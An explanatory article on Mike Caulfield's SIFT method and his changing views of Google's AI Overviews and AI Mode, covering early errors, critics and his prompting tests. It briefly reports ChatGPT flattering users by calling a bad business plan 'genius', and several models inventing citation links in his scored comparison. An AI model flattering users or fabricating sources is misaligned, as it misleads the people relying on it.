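# Mike Caulfield on AI search answers and Google's AI Overviews

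## Caulfield's work on search, and what Google changed in 2024

Mike Caulfield is a researcher and teacher in information literacy, the skill of finding information and judging how far to trust it. He created SIFT, a four-step method for checking claims online, which hundreds of universities now teach, according to the speaker's note for his *Masterclass Workshop* (2025). Since 2024 he has also written about search engines that answer questions with text from a language model. Most of that writing concerns two Google products, AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are summaries that Google has placed above its ordinary results for some queries since May 2024, starting in the US. AI Mode is a separate conversational search that followed in 2025. He has been ambivalent about both products, and his view has changed over time.

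### SIFT and the case against checklists

The four steps in Caulfield's 2019 post *SIFT (The Four Moves)* are Stop, Investigate the source, Find better coverage, and Trace claims, quotes and media to their original context. Stopping means asking, before you read, whether you know the site and its reputation, and pausing again later if your checking has strayed from what you wanted to know. Investigating the source should take about a minute. Someone watching a video on the benefits of milk ought to know if the dairy industry made it, though Caulfield adds that the industry may still be right. The third step is for readers who care about a claim and not about the page that carried it. If the Save the Koalas Foundation announces that koalas are extinct, it may be better to look for other reporting than to research the foundation. The last step is to trace a clipped video or a research finding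 back to where it first appeared, to see whether the retelling was fair.

Caulfield designed these steps after watching people struggle with search. In *Google Search's AI is (or should be) about cognitive load*, his first essay on Google's AI summaries, he recalls more than a decade of observing students work through Google results, a task he calls "mentally taxing". He argues that SIFT lowers cognitive load, the amount a person must hold in mind at once while doing a task, by putting the decisions in a series. His model is the "fast and frugal tree", a short chain of questions in which any single answer can settle the matter. A searcher asks whether a source is good enough for their purpose. If it is, they carry on. If it isn't, they drop it, forget it and run a better search. Forgetting the rejected page accounts for much of the reduction in load, because the searcher no longer has to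 keep it in mind while judging the next one.

The CRAAP test, a checklist from California State University, Chico, has students examine a page for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose, which leaves them to combine five partial judgements. Caulfield also objects, on his project website Check, Please!, that the test derives from the criteria libraries used to build their collections, which he calls a poor fit for the open web. SIFT instead sends the reader off the page, often in under 30 seconds, to see what others say about it. In their research at Stanford, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew had found professional fact-checkers doing much the same, a habit called "lateral reading".

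His more general complaint is that checklists give students things to think about when they need things to do. In *The Fast and Frugal Needs of the Online Reader*, Caulfield (2018) asked whether the answer might be to get students to "think less" about the media that reaches them. Years later, in *SIFT for AI*, he was still making fun of a Facebook-sponsored guide named "E.S.C.A.P.E. Junk News", which had four or five questions under each of its six letters. He grants that such lists can make a useful class exercise. But a student who wants to know whether a site is a national newspaper or a partisan outlet will find out sooner by looking it up on Wikipedia. Caulfield tested that technique on hundreds of examples and simplified it until students only had to type something like "aclu.org wikipedia" into Google. He also dropped an early move, "circle back", from the framework because people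 found it confusing.

Caulfield writes that SIFT outperforms checklists and that people of any age can learn to search well in little time. He bases this on years of practice and research but gives no figures, so it is hard to tell from his writing how much better SIFT works. He also reports that some students improved little, and that one of the strongest correlates was basic reading comprehension, not their beliefs or their scores on the usual measures of media literacy.

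### *Verified* and the results-page vibe

Caulfield and Wineburg presented the method to a general audience in *Verified*, a guide to judging what to trust on the internet, which the University of Chicago Press published in November 2023. The book is almost entirely about ordinary search. They had sent off their final pages a week before ChatGPT appeared, and then begged the publisher for six more pages for a postscript.

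The book teaches readers to read what Caulfield calls the "search result page vibe" (the "fancier word" is gestalt). Before clicking on anything, they scan the whole page and ask what the results together reveal about the topic and about the search. In its review, Oregon State Ecampus (2023) highlighted the book's comparison with a spider's web, which nobody could understand from a single strand.

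The habit matters because hardly anyone has written the exact page you want, which is why Caulfield compares the web to a thrift shop. Suppose a person asks whether better sneakers would help plantar fasciitis, a painful foot condition. The web has pages from shoe companies, a magazine's list of best shoes, a Reddit thread, and a trial of insoles in a Lithuanian medical journal. In Caulfield's experience, the results that address such a question directly are nearly always the weakest ones or the ones selling something, while the solid ones address a slightly different question. A reader who notices this can reword the query. "Shoes plantar fasciitis" used to work better than the full question because it matched the subject of a longer, more reputable article, which the reader could then search for the word "shoes".

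Most people never learn any of this. They skim, or start at the top and read. Caulfield thinks schools and libraries could have taught it at scale but didn't, and these untaught searchers stand to gain most from a summary that pieces the information together for them.

### How Google produces an AI Overview

Google generates AI Overviews by combining a customized version of Gemini, its family of language models, with its existing search systems. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says that, unlike a chatbot's answer, an overview is supposed to contain only information that high-quality web results support.

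A later Google document, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, covers the same process in more detail, and Schwartz (2026) quotes the main steps in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. Google's ordinary ranking first returns results, and the system checks that they are relevant to the query. The model then receives snippets from those pages as the basis for the overview. It may also run related searches, which Google calls "query fan-out", to cover other parts of the question. It writes the answer from what it has found and links to supporting pages. When choosing which of these links to display, Google weighs relevance and quality against a clear layout and diverse sources.

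The model writes an overview from snippets, so it may be summarizing extracts rather than the full articles. The overview shows only a selection of links, chosen partly for layout reasons.

Many searches produce no overview. Google says it shows one only when its systems predict that it will add something and have high confidence in the answer's quality. It tries to avoid showing overviews on highly sensitive or dangerous topics, and it limits them in "data voids", searches for which the web has little good information.

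### The errors of May 2024 and Google's defence

The background to that last precaution is the US launch of AI Overviews, which Google announced in May 2024 at I/O, its annual developer conference. Within a couple of weeks, people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. The two best remembered were about eating rocks and using glue to keep the cheese on a pizza.

Google replied in a blog post that some of these were real and many were not. It said people had faked the screenshots in which overviews seemed to condone leaving dogs in cars or smoking while pregnant. The rocks answer was real, but practically nobody had asked "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread. Almost nothing serious had been written on the subject, so the overview drew on and linked to a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished on its website. The glue answer came from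 a discussion forum, where Google's systems had failed to recognize a joke or a troll. In a small number of other cases, the model had misread a web page.

Google said it had made more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries, less use of satirical content, and limits on user-generated content that could mislead. It also restricted overviews for types of queries where they had not proved helpful, and tightened the rules for health searches.

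Google's explanation is plausible. By its account, the model didn't make up the answer about rocks but accurately summarized a source that no sensible person would have relied on. SIFT's second and fourth steps can catch this kind of failure if the reader looks at the source. The reassurances in the same post are less well supported. Google said its tests found overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, the highlighted extracts it already showed with links to web pages, but it gave no accuracy rate for either. It also reported content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure counts things like harmful or obscene material, so it is of little use for judging how often overviews are simply wrong.

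Google's case for AI Overviews is stronger than its handling of the errors might suggest. Some questions used to take several searches, and an overview gives the gist of a complicated topic at once, with links for going further. Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) reports that people who use overviews search more, are more satisfied with their results, visit a wider range of websites for complex questions, and tend to stay longer on the pages they click. These are Google's own findings, however, presented without the data behind them. The problem Google says it is solving is close to the one Caulfield had watched students fail at for ten years.

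Critics dispute the part about links. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, said on On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* that the links are "small and buried" and that about 60% of searches now end without a click to another site. According to Germain, Google says it is keeping links and wants to send people to other websites.

### AI Mode and the search page in 2026

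AI Mode began in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers. According to PPC Land's *Google Search gets agents, a new search box and Gemini 3.5*, it opened to all US users on May 20 that year and expanded to over 40 more countries in October.

An overview appears above the search results, while AI Mode replaces the results page with a longer answer and lets the user ask follow-up questions. It keeps the context, so someone who has compared cats with dogs can ask "Which one lives longer?" and get an answer about cats and dogs. It accepts photographs and speech. It uses query fan-out more heavily than overviews do, issuing many searches at once across subtopics, and draws on Google's shopping data and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. It also answers far more queries than overviews do, and shows a list of links when confidence is low. The same question can produce different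 text and links in the two products.

Google is fairly open about AI Mode's weaknesses. In rare cases, it may confidently state something false or misinterpret a page. If most web content on a topic leans one way, the answer may too. Differently worded questions, such as "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?", can also produce different answers.

The gap between the two products has since narrowed. In May 2026 Google redesigned its search box, the first big change to it in over 25 years. Google's *A new era for AI Search* describes a box that expands for long questions, suggests ways to phrase them, and takes images, files, videos and open browser tabs as well as text. A user can ask a follow-up from an AI Overview and pass into AI Mode without starting again. VentureBeat's *Google just redesigned the search box for the first time* described this as merging the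 two into one search flow. Ordinary results remain, but in August Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* that some overviews had begun to expand by themselves, pushing those results down the page. In October, however, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses* that Google was moving links higher in its AI answers, and Budaraju (2026), in *More ways to connect with the web from Search*, announced more context about sources.

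Google counted more than 1.5 billion users of AI Overviews in May 2025 and 2.5 billion a year later, according to iPhone in Canada's *Google Search Gets Its Biggest AI Upgrade in 25 Years* (2026). By then, AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users. But it accounted for only 6.8% of searches in October 2026, according to data from the analytics firm Similarweb in Goodwin's *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (2026). So for now, far more people see AI summaries they did not ask for than choose to converse with Google's AI.

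### Caulfield's ties to Google

Caulfield has worked with Google, whose product he assesses. In a footnote to an August 2025 post, he disclosed "occasional paid consulting for Google" on information literacy, covering both search and AI, and added that it is not his day job. He had also mentioned, in the essay on cognitive load, earlier work with Google when he was at the Center for an Informed Public, a research center at the University of Washington.

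The most visible product of the relationship is Super Searchers, a training program that teaches librarians and the public to check what they find on Google. According to Check, Please!'s *Google Super Searchers*, development dates to October 2021, and the program launched through the Public Library Association in August 2023. Caulfield based it directly on SIFT. It also teaches people to use "About this result", a Google panel with background on the website behind each search result. The program is available in a dozen languages, and more than 11,000 educators in India have taken the training.

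Super Searchers has since moved toward AI, as has Google's search page. The Public Library Association's *Super Searchers & Meet LEO* presents a 2025 version that covers information from generative AI and credits Caulfield's work as the foundation. Google's current online course, *Super Searchers*, teaches SIFT together with AI Mode. Its description names no author, so it is unclear how much of the AI Mode material is Caulfield's. He was teaching the same combination by then, in an October 2025 masterclass titled "From Search to AI Mode". The money and the shared curriculum are relevant to his later, warmer remarks about AI Mode, but he had also already worked with Google when he first criticized its AI summaries.

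## An answer from nowhere: the criticism of AI summaries

Caulfield's criticism of AI summaries starts from the economics of the web. In his essay on cognitive load, he points out that people write web pages to earn money or status. A plumber promotes a business, and a research hospital posts an FAQ as public outreach. But nobody gains either by answering a searcher's exact question, so the searcher must assemble an answer from pages written for other purposes.

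At the start of the twentieth century, the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet planned the Mundaneum, a catalogue of all the world's knowledge on cross-referenced index cards. It would have included a card on whether better shoes help plantar fasciitis. Caulfield thinks Otlet's plan never had a business model, because people will pay for books and articles but not for summary paragraphs. A language model can now write that paragraph on demand, whether or not anyone would have paid a person to write it.

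The essay dates from around the middle of 2024. Necessary Nuance's *We Need to Talk About Google. Again*, a librarian's newsletter written soon after the US launch of AI Overviews, cites it as recent.

### The summary about shoes

Caulfield found that Google's AI summary on shoes and plantar fasciitis got the general picture right, matching the consensus of the search results that shoes might help. It also included terms a newcomer might not know, such as "heel cups" and "arch support", which a reader could then look for on other pages. This is close to what he wants students to learn from the vibe of a results page, so his "charitable interpretation" is that the summary gives the vibe to people who have trouble reading it for themselves.

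But he called it "lousy" as an answer, partly because it was "an answer from nowhere". Shoe companies had written many of the pages in the results, and Caulfield could not tell whether the advice came from the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American medical center, or from New Balance, which sells sneakers. He compared the AI to a blender set to purée. The source matters because a shoe company has an obvious reason to say that shoes help. Caulfield shows that a reader would struggle to tell if a company had influenced the summary, but he doesn't show that any did.

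Overviews came with links, but according to Necessary Nuance, readers at the time could not easily see them without expanding the summary. Even with a list of links, readers can't necessarily tell which page a particular sentence came from.

He also found the advice on hard and soft soles confusing, including an unexplained phrase about deforming with resistance. As far as he could tell from his own research, a hard, raised sole with a cushioned heel was better. He names no source for this, so his correction has a little of the same fault as the summary.

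His last complaint was that if he had relied on the AI summary, he would have missed advice he hadn't thought to ask for. He had asked only which shoes to wear, but when he did the search himself, he kept seeing advice to wear shoes whenever your feet touch the ground, even indoors. This turned out to be one of the more important things he learned.

Google could fix part of this by writing a better summary that mentions wearing shoes indoors. The other part is harder to fix, because people learn by putting the information together themselves. *Necessary Nuance* argues that the benefit of a summary comes from the act of summarizing: weighing perspectives, coming across the unexpected, and understanding the material well enough to put it in your own words. The education writer Stephen Downes quotes Tony Hirst's similar point that skimming a set of resources and finding no answer "tells you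 something". This fits the definition of understanding that Caulfield gave a year later in *Comparing the wrong things*, which is knowing the "structure and significance" of the discourse and evidence around a claim rather than holding the right beliefs.

Caulfield, however, noticed the advice about indoor shoes as an expert in search, and untrained searchers might have missed it even on the full results page. The example is therefore good evidence of what skilled searchers lose by relying on a summary, but weaker evidence for everyone else.

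### Will people stop at the summary?

Caulfield was most worried that the summary "looks like an answer". He thought it might be useful as one step in a search, but that only works if the reader takes the next step. Stopping at a summary about shoes will probably do little harm, but it would be worse to stop at one that recommends drinking your own urine, which is the example he gives. One of his readers, who had once hoped that students could use ChatGPT for "stepping stone" sources early in their research, now expected them to treat anything that looked like an answer as the end of the process.

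This worry was a prediction, unlike the three complaints, which Caulfield based on a summary he had examined. The students he had watched were using ordinary Google results. In a podcast interview the following year, Teaching in Higher Ed's *Deep Background* (2025), he said he was seeing students treat AI as a single transaction, putting something in and taking whatever comes back as the answer. He gave no numbers, and he was talking about AI tools generally as well as AI search.

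In a 2024 Associated Press interview quoted by Necessary Nuance, Google's head of Search, Liz Reid, said instead that people start with the overview and then want to dig deeper, but she declined to give figures for clicks on links. The librarian was skeptical. AI summaries had led her to do extra searches too, but mostly to work out what had gone wrong.

Caulfield has written about few errors in AI Overviews. In his 2024 essay, he examines only the shoe summary in any detail, and he criticizes its content as confusing rather than plainly false. He also avoids the most famous errors, the glue and rocks examples. He said on Teaching in Higher Ed that he tends not to like them because people have often constructed such cases to make the system break. That is fair for the rocks, since Google also said that practically nobody had asked that question. It's less fair for the glue, because a cook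 might well ask why cheese slides off a pizza.

Caulfield prefers examples of errors on everyday questions that affect people's lives, such as where to vote. The models he tried sometimes gave a polling place that was four years out of date or another state's voter ID rules. But these were early models that could not search the web, so their errors are weak evidence about AI Overviews.

Necessary Nuance has a better record of everyday failures. The librarian asked Google for fruits that end in "um" and got a list in which nothing ended in "um" and the only real food was coconut. The source was an obvious joke on the question-and-answer site Quora. She tried similar searches for a week, and the results changed but never answered the question. One included Eurofruit, a trade magazine. She also asked about the signed language in a *Planet of the Apes* film, and the overview seemed to imply that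 American Sign Language is a "broken" language. She traced this to a flashcard on the study site Quizlet, probably made by a student. Some overviews cited Poe, a chatbot site, so Google's AI was summarizing another AI's output.

Google's search results were also at fault. When she repeated the fruit search in another browser, she got no overview, but Google still highlighted the Quora joke at the top of the page. As she says, a summary of bad results will be no better than the results. These errors are from mid-2024, and Google has changed both its models and its search page a great deal since then.

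### "No answers from nowhere"

In *AI Is Not Your Friend*, an *Atlantic* essay about chatbots, Caulfield (2025) turned his complaint into a proposed rule for AI design, "no answers from nowhere". OpenAI had just withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so much that it reportedly praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick as "genius". Caulfield thought OpenAI could reduce the flattery without fixing the bigger problem, which was that people were asking chatbots for opinions in the first place.

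Caulfield took his alternative from Alison Gopnik, a researcher in cognitive development, who describes language models as "cultural technologies" that, like the printed book or the search engine, give people access to what other people know. If you asked about a business idea, a chatbot following his rule would show how an investor might think through the plan and link each concern to published sources. For an unusual idea, it could add cases in which investors had been wrong. It would also separate the points on which informed people largely agree from those they still argue about, and leave you to form your own opinion.

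Caulfield compares AI summaries to turn-by-turn navigation, which gives drivers exactly what they need at each moment, but leaves many still not understanding the layout of their city years after moving there. A map shows how everything fits together, including routes the driver had not thought of. He accepts the trade-off for driving, since reading a paper map in traffic is dangerous, but he thinks the greater danger with information is never seeing the whole.

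The analogy is good, but it conflicts somewhat with Caulfield's earlier essay. There he saw a use for AI summaries because untrained searchers were overwhelmed by having to integrate so much material. A map of competing views gives some of that work back to them. He accepts that his rule is less convenient and says "that's the point", but the people he was most concerned about in 2024 may be the least able to use the map. For some questions, including his own example of where to vote, people reasonably want a single correct answer with a link to the election office.

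It's also unclear how far the rule can extend. Caulfield wants AI to avoid any opinion that isn't linked to the statements, theories or practices of identifiable people. But he also suggests that a chatbot asked to judge a user's haiku could explain how a formalist would see it, and then how someone from an experimental tradition would. The chatbot can link to formalist criticism, but since no formalist has read this haiku, it has to infer what one would say. Some of the answer therefore still comes from the model.

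In the *Atlantic* essay, Caulfield also called the output of early chatbots "information smoothies". These chatbots broke the world's knowledge into mathematical relationships and reassembled it into fluent text that nobody could trace to its sources. He thought newer systems were better because they could search the web and cite what they found.

By November he was also using the metaphor for current AI. Simmons University's *Critical Thinking in the Age of AI*, a report on his keynote there, describes the smoothie as easy to drink even though we don't know where any of the ingredients came from. One of his examples was Anthropic's model Claude, which he said draws on a lot of books, so a user may be unable to find a link to the original material. His remedy was to focus on one piece of the response and check that it has an original source. He had the audience practice this in AI Mode. They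 looked up a study, clicked until they reached the original, and then searched for its funders and any ties to industry. A reader might settle the question about the Mayo Clinic and New Balance the same way.

Caulfield doesn't think citations have solved the problem. On the Teaching in Higher Ed podcast, he called provenance "a little bit of a bolt on afterthought" in AI. Of the steps in SIFT, he found AI excellent at finding better coverage and weakest at tracing. He could still trace a historical photograph to an archive much faster by himself. The software developer Simon Willison was impressed by AI Mode but disappointed that it displays "running 5 searches" without showing what they are.

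### The case for rejecting AI summaries

Other critics think that AI summaries are no use even as a step. Another reader who commented on Caulfield's essay argued that they can increase cognitive load. In this reader's view, language models simulate discourse rather than retrieve and synthesize information, and the result looks like a synthesis because their training data contained similar text. So people who use a summary have the extra job of sifting it for nonsense.

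Even a system that summarizes well will create work if its mistakes look just like its correct sentences. Necessary Nuance compares putting AI summaries on top of a web full of junk to the nursery rhyme about the old woman who swallowed a spider to catch a fly and then a bird to catch the spider. In August 2026, Search Engine Journal similarly argued that AI leaves people with less searching to do but more checking. It cited the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, who treats cognitive load as a budget because working memory holds only about four meaningful chunks at once.

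Caulfield's explanation of SIFT strengthens this objection. SIFT saves effort because a searcher can reject a whole page and forget about it. A searcher can't easily do that with a summary blended from several pages, where one sentence may come from a hospital and the next from a shoe company. His advice to check one piece keeps the work manageable, but a searcher who finds that one sentence is sound still knows little about the others.

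The objection also applies only to people who check the summary. Those who stop there, as Caulfield feared they would, save effort but are more likely to be wrong. So a summary is unlikely to be both quick and safe unless it is accurate enough that most people don't need to check it.

The linguist Emily Bender (2024) argues in *Information is Relational* that even an accurate chatbot answer loses the context of its sources. In earlier academic papers, including work with the information scientist Chirag Shah, she had criticized the use of language models for search. In this piece, she imagines a medical search that returns links to the Mayo Clinic, the commercial site WebMD, the website of the television doctor Dr. Oz, and a patient forum. You might trust the first, have some confidence in the second, and regard Dr. Oz as a charlatan. You would want to confirm anything you read on the forum,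 but you might also find people there with the same illness. If a chatbot combines all four into one answer, you lose this context, and if you usually get your information this way, you also lose the chance to learn how the sources differ.

Drawing on the scholar Safiya Noble, Bender adds that the answer gains a misleading new context, because many people regard an automated system as objective. She advises readers to click through to the source every time and to turn off AI Overviews, or ignore them if they can't. In the long run, she would like society to treat access to information as a public good, as it did when people went to the library.

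Shah made his own case to a general audience in *AI search answers are the fast food of your information diet*, published in The Conversation. He also noted that overviews followed other features that put information directly on the results page, such as featured snippets. However, it's easier to see whose words you are reading in a snippet.

Bender and Caulfield agree that hidden sources are a problem, but they differ over what people would do without the summary. Bender's example assumes a reader who already has opinions about the Mayo Clinic and Dr. Oz. Caulfield, with his struggling students in mind, said on Teaching in Higher Ed that "people romanticize search". The students' struggles are a good reason to doubt that everyone gets the benefits Bender describes from a page of links. But they don't answer her point about the long run, because people who rarely see the sources have little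 chance to get better at judging them.

Caulfield has also responded to the claim that language models only imitate. He agrees that they don't think or reason, but he argues on Teaching in Higher Ed that a simulation can still be useful, as teachers know, and that AI became much more accurate once it could simulate reasoning about search results. In his experience, it works through a set of results better than the average person and summarizes them about as well. He is also impatient with the broader version of the claim, and in June 2025 he published a post titled *Why the "Everything is Hallucination" Argument Makes Me Roll My Eyes*.

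These replies are about search-assisted AI in general, and Caulfield offers them as impressions, without figures. His good results came largely from using Deep Background, a long set of instructions he wrote to make chatbots look for competing evidence and report who holds which view. People who get an AI Overview from a Google search haven't given it those instructions.

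## How AI answers compare with ordinary search and other AI tools

In *Comparing the wrong things*, from August 2025, Caulfield would judge AI by comparing what a person comes to understand by using it with what someone of similar ability comes to understand by searching. His impression that AI works through search results better than most people do is part of this broader argument. People typically reason that nobody should use AI because it got things wrong when they asked it something. Caulfield doesn't deny the errors, and says he is good at provoking them himself, but he thinks this reasoning compares AI with a perfectly accurate answer, which people don't reliably get from search either.

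Caulfield's example is the popular story that the traditions of the Dogon, a people of Mali, described Sirius B, a star that nobody can see without a telescope. He defines understanding as a grasp of the discourse and evidence around a claim. So for him, the main failure of someone who comes away from a search believing the story is being unaware that researchers have studied the question since the 1930s and that all their work has counted against it. This matters more to him than the false belief itself. By the same standard, someone who rejects the story only because they read in an AI answer that it's false hasn't understood much either.

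Understanding of this kind is harder to measure than accuracy. Researchers would have to watch people use each method and then test what they had learned. In a video with the post, Caulfield works through one task by searching and then in AI Mode. He finds the search full of pitfalls and dependent on skill, while AI Mode is straightforward, gives useful perspective and requires much less skill. But when he asks himself how the two would compare in general, he answers "I don't know!" His one demonstration can't answer that question, because he is an expert searcher and knows what a beginner would miss.

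Caulfield is right that an error rate means little unless we know how searchers would have done without the AI answer. Accuracy still matters to his test, though, because a summary that misreports the state of research would mislead readers about what he wants them to know. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) quotes another objection, from the data scientist David Bader, who worries less about the accuracy rate than about how many people see each mistake under Google's name. Caulfield could reply that ordinary search also misleads people on a huge scale, but searchers have at least some reason to doubt a claim on a shoe company's page and may not doubt the same claim in Google's summary.

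### Errors as unfinished investigations

Two weeks later, Caulfield published an example involving a fake photograph of Shirley Slade, an American pilot in the Second World War. *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate* (Willison, 2025), a short post about Caulfield's article of the same name, explains that AI Mode usually handled this common piece of misinformation correctly but occasionally accepted it as true. The same question can produce different answers on different tries. Caulfield then asked for the evidence for and against the image being a real photo of Slade. The reply began by describing the evidence on both sides as compelling and ended by firmly concluding that the photo was fake.

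Caulfield reserves the word "hallucination" for material that a model makes up with no basis in any source, and complains that people now use it for any mistake or imperfect summary. He doesn't apply it to the wrong first answers about Slade, which correctly summarized web pages that were themselves wrong, much as the overview about eating rocks had done. He considers many such errors "an investigation aborted too soon". In a passage quoted in kau.sh's *sorting prompt*, he says the first response is often only a first pass at what people believe about a subject. Human investigators also start with a few theories, weigh the evidence for each, and stop when they find no new explanations.

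The two kinds of error need different remedies. If the model relied on a bad page, another search may find a better one, but if it made up a study, the reader needs to click the link to discover that there is nothing there.

But none of this helps a reader who asks only once. That reader gets the wrong answer about Slade and no sign that the investigation is unfinished. Caulfield knows that many people use AI this way because he has seen his own students do it. On Teaching in Higher Ed, he described an AI whose first answer accepted a story that a man had voted for George Washington. It noted that the man lived in Connecticut, which held no popular vote in 1789, only after it was asked for evidence.

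Caulfield partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he says platforms should do more to nudge users into asking again. If a standard, neutral question improves answers as often as he believes, Google could go further and have the model work through that question before it shows an answer, so users wouldn't need to know to ask it.

First answers may also have improved. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) put questions built on false stories to several chatbots and to Google's AI Overview. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot and the AI Overview rejected the premise in its first answer. NPR chose false narratives about current events and checked the answers against fact-checkers' documents, so the test is less informative about old photographs and obscure claims that nobody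 has checked.

The wording of a single question still matters. In January 2026, researchers at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian institute that studies automated decision-making, compared Google results for ordinary queries about two conspiracy theories with results for queries a believer might type. The second set produced notably different AI Overviews, especially on lesser-known stories. People who already lean towards a false claim are therefore most likely to get a different first answer, and they may also have the least reason to ask a follow-up question.

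### What his tests of follow-ups can show

Caulfield supports his case for asking a follow-up question with over a thousand tests, which he ran in summer 2025 while working with Google on teaching materials for AI Mode. An automatic grader he had built scored the answers. *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* reports that almost any neutral follow-up improved the answer on average, even one as plain as "What should a person know about this issue?" The most useful for what he teaches was an evidence-focused follow-up, which asks for the evidence for and against a claim. He thinks a second prompt helps because the model spends more time on the subject and has more context, and because the follow-up often picks out the part that matters.

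Caulfield gives no scores, test questions or marking criteria, and says he was writing without his list in front of him. So it's impossible to tell how large the average improvement was, how often a follow-up spoiled a good answer, or whether his grader simply preferred longer and more balanced-looking text. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran 12-turn conversations with prompts ranging from a vague "improve it" to specific guidance. Where they could, they used firmer measures, checking code with unit tests and mathematics against known answers. Few questions about the news can be checked this way. Caulfield's tests also graded text rather than people, so they can't settle the comparison with search that he had asked for in August.

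*Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, a 2024 paper, found that naively prompting a model again made its answers markedly less accurate, and that models tended to apologize and abandon what they had said. This doesn't necessarily contradict Caulfield, who concluded from a very small test in September 2025 that "Are you sure?" was a bad follow-up. A request for evidence doesn't imply that the first answer was wrong, and in AI Mode it can set off new searches. He also argues that people don't need to know the right answer in advance for asking for evidence to work, though they do need to make a habit of it, because a convincing wrong answer won't prompt them to ask.

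Caulfield's fullest worked example starts with a social media post that linked *Bowling Alone*, Robert Putnam's book about the decline of American community life, to Bowlero, a company that was buying up local bowling alleys. The post claimed that Bowlero was hostile to the leagues that used to fill them. Caulfield pasted the post into AI Mode and didn't read the reply, which he treats as the AI "warming up". Then he asked for the evidence for and against Bowlero being bad for league play.

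The first answer understood the connection to Putnam, but its opening mostly restated the post. The second opened with the dispute between critics, who say the company is ruining the sport by favouring profitable parties, and the company and its supporters, who say bowling centers can't survive any other way. It also reported that league fees seem to rise in many places after a takeover. When Caulfield asked for the evidence without first pasting in the post, he got something closer to advice on whether to go bowling there that evening, so the first step helps the second answer even if nobody reads the first.

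Caulfield was most struck that one busy Saturday of casual play can bring in about $60,000, more than the roughly $50,000 a league brings in over a 36-week season. He gave no source for this figure. He noted that many of the citations were to Reddit, and suggested that a reader with more at stake should make sure the number didn't come from "some dude on Reddit". He also granted that one league's yearly income is a poor measure of what leagues are worth to a center, which can host several.

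Caulfield's defence is that he wanted to understand the argument and didn't need a bulletproof fact for that. The second answer does explain the argument better than the first, but a second question can correct one unsupported claim and introduce another. Here, the new answer presents the $60,000 as something critics "often overlook" without making clear whose point this is, and the figure supports the company.

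### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Caulfield thinks better of AI tools that can search the web than of those that can't. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it failed all of his standard fact-checking tests, and he thought it was "junk", he told Panke in *AI is less like programming and more like spreadsheets*. He changed his mind after these tools gained search. By the time of that interview, in the second half of 2025, he started with AI rather than Google for any question with depth. He still used Google for simple facts, such as how old Sharon Osbourne was when she married.

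Much of this experience came from Deep Background, a prompt of about 3,000 words that Caulfield first developed in March 2025 as SIFT Toolbox. If the user types "another round", the model searches again for evidence against its last conclusion, for more depth and for new angles. In *How structuring AI-assisted search as a "narrated exploration" got better answers*, he describes asking about the snow in *The Wizard of Oz*. The first round made it look nearly certain that the snow was asbestos, but the second found evidence that it might have been crushed gypsum.

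Caulfield wants users to watch which side the evidence increasingly favors. If good sources for one side remain easy to find while those for the other become scarce and poor, that is a reason to stop searching. He also found a conclusion easier to take in when he had seen it change. He later removed a section that gave a fact-checker's verdict because people focused on the verdict and ignored the rest.

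Caulfield compared several models in mid-2025, after the US health department published its "MAHA Report". The report cited a study of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder as evidence that stimulants helped for only 14 months. Closely supervised medication worked best in the study's 14-month randomized trial. The supervision then ended, and by three years the groups were taking medication about equally regularly and had similar symptoms. The follow-up therefore couldn't show that the drugs had stopped working. Caulfield compares the report's reasoning to sending personal trainers to people with bad hips, taking the trainers away, and concluding that stretching doesn't help hips.

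In *Differences in link hallucination and source comprehension across different large language models*, Caulfield first asked seven models, without his prompt, whether the study supported the report's claim. OpenAI's o3 did fairly well, but the other six failed, mostly by repeating the claim. He then took four models through a fixed series of steps with his prompt. A model could earn 50 points for each of three things a good answer should explain, and lost 20 for every link that led nowhere or to the wrong document.

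| Model, mid-2025 | Points for the answer (out of 150) | Invented links | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 150 | 0 | 150, on a shortened test |
| Gemini 2.5 | 100 | 9 | −80 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 50 | 7 | −90 |

Gemini's answer was much better with the prompt than without it, and its first ten or so links were fine. Later links were less reliable, and by the end about half of the new ones were made up. One reference named a real psychology paper but linked to a paper on dentistry. These were hallucinations in Caulfield's narrow sense. He told Panke that he would have recommended Gemini if he had clicked only the first few links. Further rounds can therefore improve what an answer says while its sourcing gets worse. ChatGPT 4.1's answer didn't improve, because the model treated "another round" as a request to repeat itself.

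The test used one question and one scored session per model, and Caulfield had developed the prompt largely on Claude. He wondered whether his demand for a source for everything was more than some systems could handle. In perhaps the most telling result, Claude Sonnet 4 failed when he simply asked the question, apparently answering without a search, but earned full marks with his prompt, so the instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

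Caulfield said in mid-2025 that he had never seen Claude invent a link in thousands of tests. That record doesn't cover claims that come without a link, which was his complaint about Claude's book knowledge in November 2025.

Companies have since replaced all of these models. According to The Deep View, Google was using Gemini 2 for the most complex questions in AI Overviews in October 2025 and had switched to Gemini 3 by February 2026. Caulfield's mid-2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to which tool to choose now, though his method of clicking every link remains more useful.

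### AI Mode, paid tools and AI Overviews

Caulfield turned to AI Mode because it was free, part of Google Search, and didn't require a login. At Simmons University, he said that the paid versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT were better. But he had realized that most people wouldn't pay for them, or begin a chat by pasting in a prompt that had by then grown to 3,500 words. So he went back to short techniques that people could remember, as he had with SIFT.

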